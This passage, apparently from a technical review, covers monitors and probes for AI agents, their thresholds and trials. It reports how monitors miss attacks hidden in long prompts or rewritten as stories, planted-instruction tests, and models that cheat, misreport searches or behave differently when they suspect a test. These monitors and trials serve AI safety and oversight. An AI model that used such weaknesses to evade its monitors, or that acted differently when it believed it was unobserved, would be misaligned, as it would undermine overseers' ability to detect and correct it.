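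A team often knows something about the unfamiliar inputs its model might meet. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that compare an image with written names. Given only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best of these models missed 71.8% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Adding names of similar objects, generated by a language model, cut this to 51.3%. Adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects cut it to 6.0%. That last result isn't achievable in practice because the names came from the test's answers, but it shows that the model's features contained enough information to detect most of the images.

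Under this reply, the knowledge still has to come from outside the familiar data. A team can therefore start by listing the exclusions it already knows about, which takes little work. For an image reader trained only on scans of adults, checking the patient's age is a more dependable way to catch a child's scan than any score in this section.

Another reply is that a gate needs to predict errors, and novelty matters only as a cause of them. A scan from a new hospital may be unfamiliar but easy to read. Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would rather have a model that copes with such changes than one that flags them. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting wrong answers. A monitor therefore probably needs both a novelty score and an error score,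 and a test set that includes both unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model gets wrong.

### SafetyCage and PAGER

SafetyCage combines an error detector with checks that help a person understand each alert. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025), in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, choose its threshold using labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. They pick the value with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

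MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct alerts and false alarms, FN is the number of missed errors, and TN is the number of correct answers that raised no alert. An MCC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means detection no better than chance. A detector that never raises an alert scores 0, even if the classifier is right 99% of the time.

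After an alert, SafetyCage can retrieve similar past mistakes, check whether the input is an outlier, or test whether small changes to the input alter the answer. In a test on heart disease, the detector correctly flagged a prediction for a patient whose age was extreme for the dataset. In another test, a model wrongly classified a film review as positive, and seven of ten paraphrases of the review reversed the answer.

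| Task | Classifier accuracy | Share flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
| Heart disease | 85% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Film reviews | Not given | Not given | 0.38 |

The digit test had 1,000 images, so the classifier made about 30 errors and the detector raised about 26 alerts. An MCC of 0.48 implies that about 14 alerts were correct and the detector missed about 16 errors. For heart disease, the detector was right about whether to flag a decision 87% of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 85% of the time. These detectors are informative, but they miss too many errors to justify labelling every unflagged decision safe.

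PAGER is for models that predict a number, such as a temperature or a price, instead of a class. Its developers, at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) and elsewhere, presented it in 2024. It distinguishes between familiar inputs, inputs that resemble the training data but fall outside its range, and inputs of an unforeseen kind. Epistemic uncertainty can be low even when the risk of error is high, so PAGER adds a nonconformity score, which measures inconsistency with the training data. Both scores come from a single model, so there is no need to train several.

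According to LLNL, PAGER consistently outperformed leading methods based on epistemic uncertainty alone. The laboratory is starting to use it in physics simulations, where a fast model stands in for slower code. If PAGER flags a step, the simulation runs the slower code for that step, then returns to the fast model. This is a good use of deferral because the fallback is reliable and needs no human attention.

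Results from materials science are a reason to test any such detector on local data first. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers models that predict properties of materials, every detector that needed no labelled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings.

### The four areas of the driving standard

Detectors work on one input at a time. The driving standard ISO 21448 deals with unfamiliar situations before release by sorting scenarios into four areas.

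| Area | Scenarios | Purpose of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirm that the system still handles them safely |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Measure the risk and check that changes to the system reduce it |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Find them, so that developers can deal with them |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Find them where possible and add them to area 1 |

Suppose a car brakes sharply for a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van. The scenario is in area 3 until someone thinks of it or a test drive reveals it, which moves it to area 2. If the developers fix the problem and repeated tests confirm the fix, it moves to area 1. The aim is to enlarge area 1 and make the risk from areas 2 and 3 acceptably small.

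Testers can work through known scenarios with a checklist, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example through long drives in varied conditions or randomly generated simulations. Testing can't show that area 3 is empty. By the same arithmetic as before, 299 independent trips without a new hazard give 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of such trips contain one. Some of area 3 therefore remains at release. Novelty detectors may catch part of it, and user reports may reveal more.

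### Unfamiliar tasks for language models

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model, because its training text is vast and often unpublished. Researchers usually choose one set of questions to treat as familiar and another as unfamiliar. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, treats a set of science questions as familiar, then tests whether uncertainty scores separate it from other science questions (a small shift) and from law or medical questions (a large one).

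Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, a small and now old language model, trained to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. At a 5% false alarm rate, four uncertainty scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But those pairs use the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. The scores also missed 83% to 88% of inputs from a different task, built from questions about Wikipedia articles, which is more worrying.

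The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of Llama language models in which fine-tuning on familiar data could improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang's finding about images is a reason for caution, because question sets differ in length, layout and style as well as subject. A detector could tell two sets apart by their format and then miss a new task in a familiar format. A better test for an agent would keep the wording and layout the same while changing the task or the tools it requires.

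Without such tests, there is little reason to trust a language-model monitor to detect that an agent's task is new. A cruder check is to record which tools and types of request appear in the calibration set, and label a decision unknown if it involves any others. This would miss new uses of familiar tools, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

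## Experiments on detecting high-stakes and unsafe decisions

Confidence and novelty scores don't measure how much damage an error would do, so a monitor needs a separate score for the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to estimate the stakes of a conversation, and later teams trained similar probes to detect harmful requests and actions.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short training texts. It started with pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another tries to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones. Finally, it rated the stakes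 of each message and its own confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10.

A classifier that only counted words could label 88.9% of the training texts correctly, relying on words such as "crisis" and "minor", and the researchers removed the texts that depended most on such words. The test data came from six outside datasets: chats with some harmful requests, tool use, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these too. The probes did much better than a word-based classifier on the test data, so they had learned more than vocabulary.

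A probe gives every token a score, and the six types that McKenzie and colleagues compared differ in how they combine those scores:

- Last token: use only the final token's score.
- Mean: average all the scores.
- Max: take the highest score.
- Max of rolling means: take the highest average over any 40 tokens in a row.
- Softmax: take a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more.
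- Attention: take a weighted average, with a second set of learned weights to determine how much each token counts.

Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91.

The probes also needed very little compute. The attention probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with eight billion parameters takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is fair when the monitored model has to produce them anyway to answer the user.

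At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor about 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch about 43 and the language model about 55, each with 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the language-model monitors aren't good enough to work alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter with a false alarm rate of 20% to 40%. A larger model would then read the flagged conversations, which would be at least a fifth of the traffic, so the system would cost at least about a fifth as much as running that model on everything.

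Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor. Single words could still mislead the probe. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a Barcelona itinerary. Gao later re-tested activation probes on agents, as the next section describes.

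### The cases that the test left out

McKenzie and colleagues discarded every text with a stakes rating from 4 to 7, and every text that GPT-4o rated with low confidence, from both the training and test data. The AUROC of 0.91 therefore measures how well the probes separate clearly high-stakes texts from clearly low-stakes ones, and the figures of 43% and 55% also cover only these clear cases.

For a system with an "unknown" label, the discarded cases matter most. Ideally, their scores would fall between two thresholds, and the system would label them "unknown". But the probes never trained on such cases, and the experiment doesn't show how the probes would score them. The scores could be scattered over the whole range, in which case many of these cases would be labeled low-stakes. Scoring the discarded texts would be an easy way to find out.

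The filter also mixes two kinds of case that need different treatment. A rating of 5 with high confidence means the stakes are moderate, as with a late delivery to a customer. A rating of 9 with low confidence means the decision might be very serious, and only this second kind of case is unknown in the sense used here.

Some cases were still ambiguous after filtering. When the researchers rated samples of the test data, two of them agreed with each other on whether the stakes were high or low only 78% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. A probe trained on one model's labels partly learns to reproduce how that model classifies stakes.

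### Which cases should go to a larger model

McKenzie and colleagues also built a two-stage monitor. The probe scores every case, and a language model then scores the k% of cases closest to the median probe score. The system averages the two scores for those cases. With k at 20, the language model scores the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

These probes mostly underestimated the stakes, so the most doubtful cases scored below 0.5. Sending the cases that score near 0.5 would work if the scores were calibrated. A live system usually lacks the labelled cases needed to find the right point, but it can always calculate the median of its recent scores.

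Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, except with the strongest language model. With the probe's help, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters did as well reading 40% of the cases as it did reading all of them.

However, the doubtful cases are near the median only if about half of all cases are high-stakes, as they were in the test. If 1% of live conversations are high-stakes and the probe ranks them nearly perfectly, the doubtful cases are around the 99th percentile, and the language model is instead given clearly harmless ones from the middle. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against this routing in live use, but for a different reason, which is that a high-stakes label there would prompt further checks rather than be the final answer.

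Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since designed routing for live traffic, and neither uses the median.

| System | What the larger model reads | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Cases closest to the median score | Any chosen share |
| Google DeepMind | Cases between two thresholds | About 8% |
| Anthropic | Cases above one threshold | About 5.5% |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system has two thresholds. A prompt passes if its probe score is below the lower one and counts as an attack if its score is above the upper one. The researchers tune the thresholds on validation data, giving a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare,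 a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

Combining the probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read about 8% of prompts, gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind drew on the findings for the probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini.

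Long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe that averages over all tokens, one of the better designs for McKenzie's short texts, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because the surrounding harmless text diluted their scores. An attention probe missed 88%. A probe that used the highest weighted average over any ten tokens missed 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Relying on single high-scoring tokens can cause far more false alarms, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Disguised attacks remained a problem for every design. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

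Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads every exchange and sends the high-scoring ones to a fine-tuned language model. The final score for those is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language-model score,

with both scores expressed as log-odds. The probe therefore can't block anything by itself, which suits a setting where false alarms interrupt paying customers. Combining the two also improves detection, because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the language model's than those of a second language model do. The company's auto mode for its coding agent has two stages as well.

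For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without controlling it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it read, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. That 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it isn't quite a false alarm rate, and it doesn't measure misses. The evidence on misses comes from people hired to break the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

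Both companies' designs save money by not sending inputs with low probe scores to the larger model. The whole system therefore misses any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

A harmful action may take up a few lines in a session of many thousands, so a useful alert has to identify those lines. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. The probe keeps a running memory, so its score for an action also reflects earlier messages. Training with one label per session made the probe better at identifying sessions that contained harm, but worse at locating the harm within them.

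The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks under the same 5% limit on validation sessions.

Training confounds this comparison of activations with text, because the probe had trained on chunks labelled in the same way as the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The probe's lead shrank on other data. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which scored whole sessions. On single requests, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Like McKenzie's test, this one leaves out unclear cases. A language model labelled the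 chunks by answering a series of policy questions, and the researchers excluded a chunk from training and scoring when the answers didn't settle whether it was harmful.

A probe needs little computation, but running it still takes hardware and time. When the probe shared the main model's graphics processors and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by 0.6%.

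*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) cites a warning by Fomin and colleagues that probes on agents may detect the situation instead of the action. An agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it could then trigger the same alert as one that obeys it. The paper therefore compares calls that agents make under the same pressure, so that a probe can't succeed only by recognising the pressure. It also cites research in which monitors that read only text often did as well as probes.

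This matters more for the "unsafe" label than for "high-stake". Stakes depend largely on the situation, so a probe for high stakes works as intended if it recognises a hospital or a production database. A monitor for unsafe actions has to distinguish between different actions in the same hospital.

### False alarms, detection and delay

Schirmer and colleagues tested how many failures a monitor catches, and how soon, under a fixed limit on false alarms. In their mathematics experiment, two language models wrote step-by-step solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate checker, trained to judge mathematical steps, scored each step.

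The single threshold described earlier kept false alarms within the limit and caught wrong solutions about halfway through, on average. More elaborate monitors that learn how scores behave at each step caught more wrong solutions, but much later. One also exceeded the false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% settings.

The average delay covers only the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses subtle failures can look faster. A reader can ignore the first half of a wrong proof, but catching an agent's failure halfway through may be too late because the agent may already have deleted something.

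The source of the score made a large difference. For Mistral at a 30% false alarm limit, the checker caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while Mistral's own token probabilities caught about 50%. Flagging 30% of solutions at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so the token probabilities were only about 20 points better than guessing.

A 30% limit on the false positive rate is tolerable for Mistral because most of its solutions are wrong. About 740 of every 1,000 are wrong, so a monitor that catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags 30% of the correct ones raises 666 correct alerts and 78 false ones. At the same rates, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 270 false ones on 1,000 of Haiku's solutions, because only about 100 of those are wrong.

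The results on harmful content also depended on the score, even though both experiments used the same threshold method. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, a small checker trained on that dataset caught nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, the general-purpose checker Llama Guard caught less than 80%. The FineHarm result is close to a best case, since few teams have a checker trained on data that matches their own traffic this closely.

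### Confidence values fixed by rule

Not every monitor learns its scores. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, presents a monitor that checks an agent's actions against 170 rules and 42 text patterns before they run. It returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, plus a confidence value that depends only on what matched:

| Evidence found | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A suspicious sequence, such as reading a secret file, encoding it and sending it out | 0.97 |
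| Both a risk pattern and a broken rule | 0.95 |
| One of the two | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.60 |
| The monitor itself failed | 0.30 |

These values rise with the evidence that an action is dangerous. A team that mistook them for confidence that the action is safe, and ran everything scoring 0.95 or above, would run only the actions with the most evidence of danger.

These values also aren't estimates of the chance that the verdict is right. In Yang's main test of 300 cases, more than 90% of the actions that AgentTrust allowed were labeled safe, yet an allowed action with no evidence against it gets 0.60. A routine command and a dangerous one that no rule covers both get "allow" at 0.60, so the value can't be used to identify unknown decisions. Sending everything at 0.60 to a person would mean reviewing every routine command.

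Rules are practical because they need no training data, a check takes about two milliseconds, and a reviewer can see which rule raised the alert. AgentTrust also sensibly sends an action to review when the monitor breaks down. In the main test, it missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe ones. A basic list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. However, Yang wrote both the rules and the labels, so AgentTrust may do worse elsewhere.

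Adding a language model to check every action the rules didn't block cut misses to 0.8% but raised false alarms to 9.0%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the model adds about 1,460 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it catches. At the earlier cost of 5 per review, it is worth adding only if missing a dangerous action costs more than about 7,300.

Fixed rules can also do worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that withheld an agent's answer when it detected signs of a problem. In one comparison, it withheld 186 answers, 100 of which would have been wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones, because the agent was wrong 70% of the time. One rule that looked for numbers was faulty because it matched list numbering and parts of dates. In another test, a rule that looked for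 failed tool calls did much better, with 85% of its alerts correct. However, there was little left for it to catch once the agent received better descriptions of its tools.

A team can calibrate fixed values by replacing each one with the share of actions at that value that turned out to be safe, but this still leaves only five possible cutoffs. A learned score ranks cases more finely, but it needs labelled examples and shifts when the inputs change. Rules seem best suited to dangers that people can list in advance, such as deleting files or sending money, and learned scores to dangers that depend on context.

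### Combining stakes with confidence

A monitor with both a stakes score and a confidence score can treat four kinds of decision differently.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act, and check a random sample later | Retry, ask the user or try a stronger model |
| High stakes | Get a person's approval before acting | Hold the action, find the missing information, then ask a person |

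The request to "clean up old branches" belongs in the bottom right of the table, because the wording is ambiguous and the deletion is irreversible. "Delete every remote branch merged before June" belongs in the bottom left, because the request is clear and a person only needs to confirm the list of branches. A separate check for unsafe actions should come before the table, since an agent can be very confident that it is carrying out a harmful request correctly.

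The two scores can come from different kinds of monitor. Rules can assign many actions to a row based only on the tool used, and a stakes probe can classify actions whose stakes depend on context. For the columns, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that simple probes can detect errors in an agent's tool calls, including kinds of error not in their training data.

A team that has calibrated both scores can use the cost rule instead of four boxes. Let h be the probability that a decision is high-stakes, and suppose an error costs 50,000 if it is and 50 if it isn't. If the chance of error doesn't depend on the stakes, the average cost of an error is

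L = 50,000h + 50(1 − h).

With a review cost of 5, the system should act only if its confidence is above 1 − 5/L.

| Chance that the decision is high-stakes (h) | Average cost of an error (L) | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 0.95 |
| 1% | about 550 | 0.991 |
| 10% | about 5,000 | 0.999 |

Even a small chance of high stakes therefore calls for much more confidence. A decision with a confidence of 0.98 can go ahead only if h is below 0.4%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of decisions meets that limit, a team would have to check about 750 of them and find no high-stakes ones. The probes in McKenzie's experiment would first need recalibrating, because they underestimated the stakes and half of their test cases were high-stakes.

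The most dangerous error in this scheme is for the stakes monitor to miss a high-stakes decision, because that decision then falls in the top row, where confidence alone determines what happens. At a 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie's best probe would miss about 570 of every 1,000 high-stakes decisions. If the confidence gate then let 80% of those through, about 456 would go ahead without review. Lowering the stakes threshold would catch more of them but would also send more harmless decisions to people.

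## Trials of alerts before release

The estimate that 456 high-stakes decisions would go ahead without review used a benchmark's miss rate and an assumed confidence gate. Before a team lets a monitor stop its agent, the team needs rates measured on its own tasks, at the threshold it will use. A trial can provide most of these rates if the team takes the steps in the right order.

### The steps of a trial

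For the coding agent that deletes branches, a trial could go as follows.

1. Define the event to catch, the moment of scoring and the unit that counts as one alarm. The event might be a command that deletes a branch the user didn't ask to delete, scored just before it runs. The unit might be one user request, including any retries. Writing this down exposes disagreements, such as whether deleting a branch that colleagues can restore counts.
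2. Collect labelled cases, and keep all versions of the same task together when dividing them into sets. If two people label the same cases differently, the definition is too vague, which is hard to see from the definition alone.
3. Choose the threshold using safe cases that the monitor did not train on. This shows whether there are enough independent cases to support any threshold.
4. Lock the threshold, the scoring model and the rule for counting alarms. Locking reveals nothing by itself, but a team that can still adjust the threshold after seeing the test results will probably get results that look too good.
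5. Measure the locked monitor once on a separate test set. This shows how many unsafe cases it catches at that threshold, and whether the false alarm rate holds on new tasks.
6. Run the monitor silently on real traffic, recording alerts without stopping anything. This shows how many alerts real requests cause, including kinds of request that nobody thought to put in the test set.
7. Let the monitor interrupt a small share of users. Silent alerts can't show how people and agents respond to being stopped. Gao cites research in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful once it intervened.

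Labelling takes most of the work, and it limits what the later steps can measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms. It estimated the miss rate from cheating examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. That caution is sensible because people probably find the easier examples by hand.

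### Four monitors at locked thresholds

The best evidence on steps 3 to 5 is an audit by Gao, which set thresholds for false alarm limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. Gao also required in advance that each monitor catch at least 80% of the cases it was meant to catch. No monitor met this requirement at both limits.

| Setting | Safe calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
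|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, main probe | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 100 | 0.922 for single attempts | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Browser agent | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

The high-stakes inputs come from the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, and the monitor combines a probe with a classifier that reads the text. Part of the shortfall comes from having only 69 safe cases for calibration. To be 95% confident of meeting the 5% limit, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest of the 69 scores, which on average flags only about one safe case in 70. At the 10% setting, the monitor flagged 2.3% of safe test cases and caught 74% of high-stakes ones. A threshold that flagged the full 5% of safe test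 cases would therefore have caught at least 74% of the high-stakes ones.

AUROC was also a poor measure of the probe's usefulness. Adding the probe to the text classifier raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%.

In the refusal setting, the monitor reads a request and predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse it. With 372 calibration cases, the 10% threshold produced nearly as many false alarms as it allowed and still caught only 78% of refusals, mainly because the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped. Gao tried training the probe to rank well only where false alarms are rare. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This improvement is only a lead to follow up, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% setting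 reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

The refusal data also show why step 2 keeps versions of a task together. Of the 969 requests in the published test set, 207 were also in the training set. On the other 762, detection at the 5% setting was 71%, so the overlap had little effect on the result this time.

### Why a good ranking caught nothing

AgentDojo is a test environment in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads. Gao had a small agent attempt each case ten times. The monitor scored the agent just after it read the planted text, to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. A case counted as unsafe if the agent carried out that goal in at least one attempt. It counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alert, so one case could count as both.

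A secondary probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. The alarm limit applies to cases, so Gao took the highest-scoring safe attempt from each of 100 calibration cases and set the 5% threshold at the second highest of those scores. An AUROC of 0.922 means that unsafe attempts usually score above safe ones, but a few safe attempts can still score above every unsafe one. None of the 38 unsafe test cases exceeded the threshold. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this, since a monitor with a true detection rate of 20% would miss all 38 only about once in 5,000 trials. The main probe, which reads the last token, caught two of the 38.

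At the 10% setting, the main probe instead raised too many false alarms, flagging 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%). A text-only monitor and a combined one each flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The two sets used different user tasks, and the limit set on the calibration cases evidently did not carry over to the test cases. The combined monitor made the same decisions as the text-only one on every unsafe case, so the probe added nothing on those cases.

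At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor flagged 14% of safe cases in a simulated Slack workspace, compared with 2.7% of safe cases overall. All the unsafe cases it caught were also in that workspace.

The choice of unit also changed the result. When Gao counted one attempt per case instead of ten, the text-only monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases (36%) at the 5% setting, compared with 5% of unsafe cases with ten. Gao did this recount after the main test, and it involves few cases. Still, a team whose agent tries each job once shouldn't rely on a trial that counted ten attempts as one unit, or the reverse.

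The browser agent worked in customer-management software. Its test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but many came from the same few task templates. The calibration set had only 23 independent safe templates, and even a 10% limit requires 29, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alerts. A dashboard would show this as a false alarm rate of 0%, so any such rate should be reported with the number of independent cases.

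Gao's audit doesn't show how often probes fail in general, because the four settings are not a random sample. Researchers had also already looked at earlier results from the first two. Both agent tests used one layer of a model with seven billion parameters, and the AgentDojo test had only one kind of attack and 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. Gao did not measure reviewers' time or the cost of blocking, and stopped at step 5. The detection rates may be quite different for a stronger agent, but the problems of counting units and independent cases arise with any model.

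### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Most locked tests use cases that somebody wrote or selected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method that uses real conversations instead. The researchers take conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models grade these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how the new model will behave after release. Once it is released, the same graders, with the same instructions, read its real conversations so the researchers can check each forecast.

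The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecasts from replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 comparisons where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Forecasts from a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in seven.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the forecasts did better for eight of those.

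The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

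An error of that size would disrupt any plan for alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of calculator hacking and flags 0.1% of other replies. The share of alerts that are correct would be 1.5% at the forecast rate of hacking and 24% at the actual rate. The monitor would miss one case per 600,000 replies or so at the forecast rate, but about one per 28,000 at the actual rate.

Replay can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behaviour. But this is only one example, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. A rare failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

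Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A model that compared real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%. The published check of forecasts against live rates covers only chat, so there is less reason to trust replays of agents.

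A team without its own logs can use public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection of such conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

### When the model suspects a test

Replay also has the advantage of looking less like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

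More recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently once in use. According to an Anthropic report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted its tests could provide much evidence.

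A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will produce fewer unsafe actions in a trial, which leaves fewer cases for measuring how often alerts miss them. The unsafe actions it does produce may also differ from those in real use, perhaps because the model hides them more carefully or less carefully. Either way, the miss rate from the trial may not hold after release.

A figure of 96% doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in 96% of runs. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better to pass tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description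 moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. It is consistent with the finding of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line reveals what the test measures as well as that there is one. A drop of that size also has a practical cost. Collecting 40 cases of cheating would take about 118 runs at the higher rate and about 570 at the lower one.

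Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's scoring, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and argues that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or less safe.

A team can rely less on the model's cooperation by writing some unsafe actions itself and passing them to the monitor. A monitor that reads only actions will score them the same way regardless of who wrote them. The method works less well for a probe, because the model's activations may differ when it processes an action it did not generate.

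### Silent running

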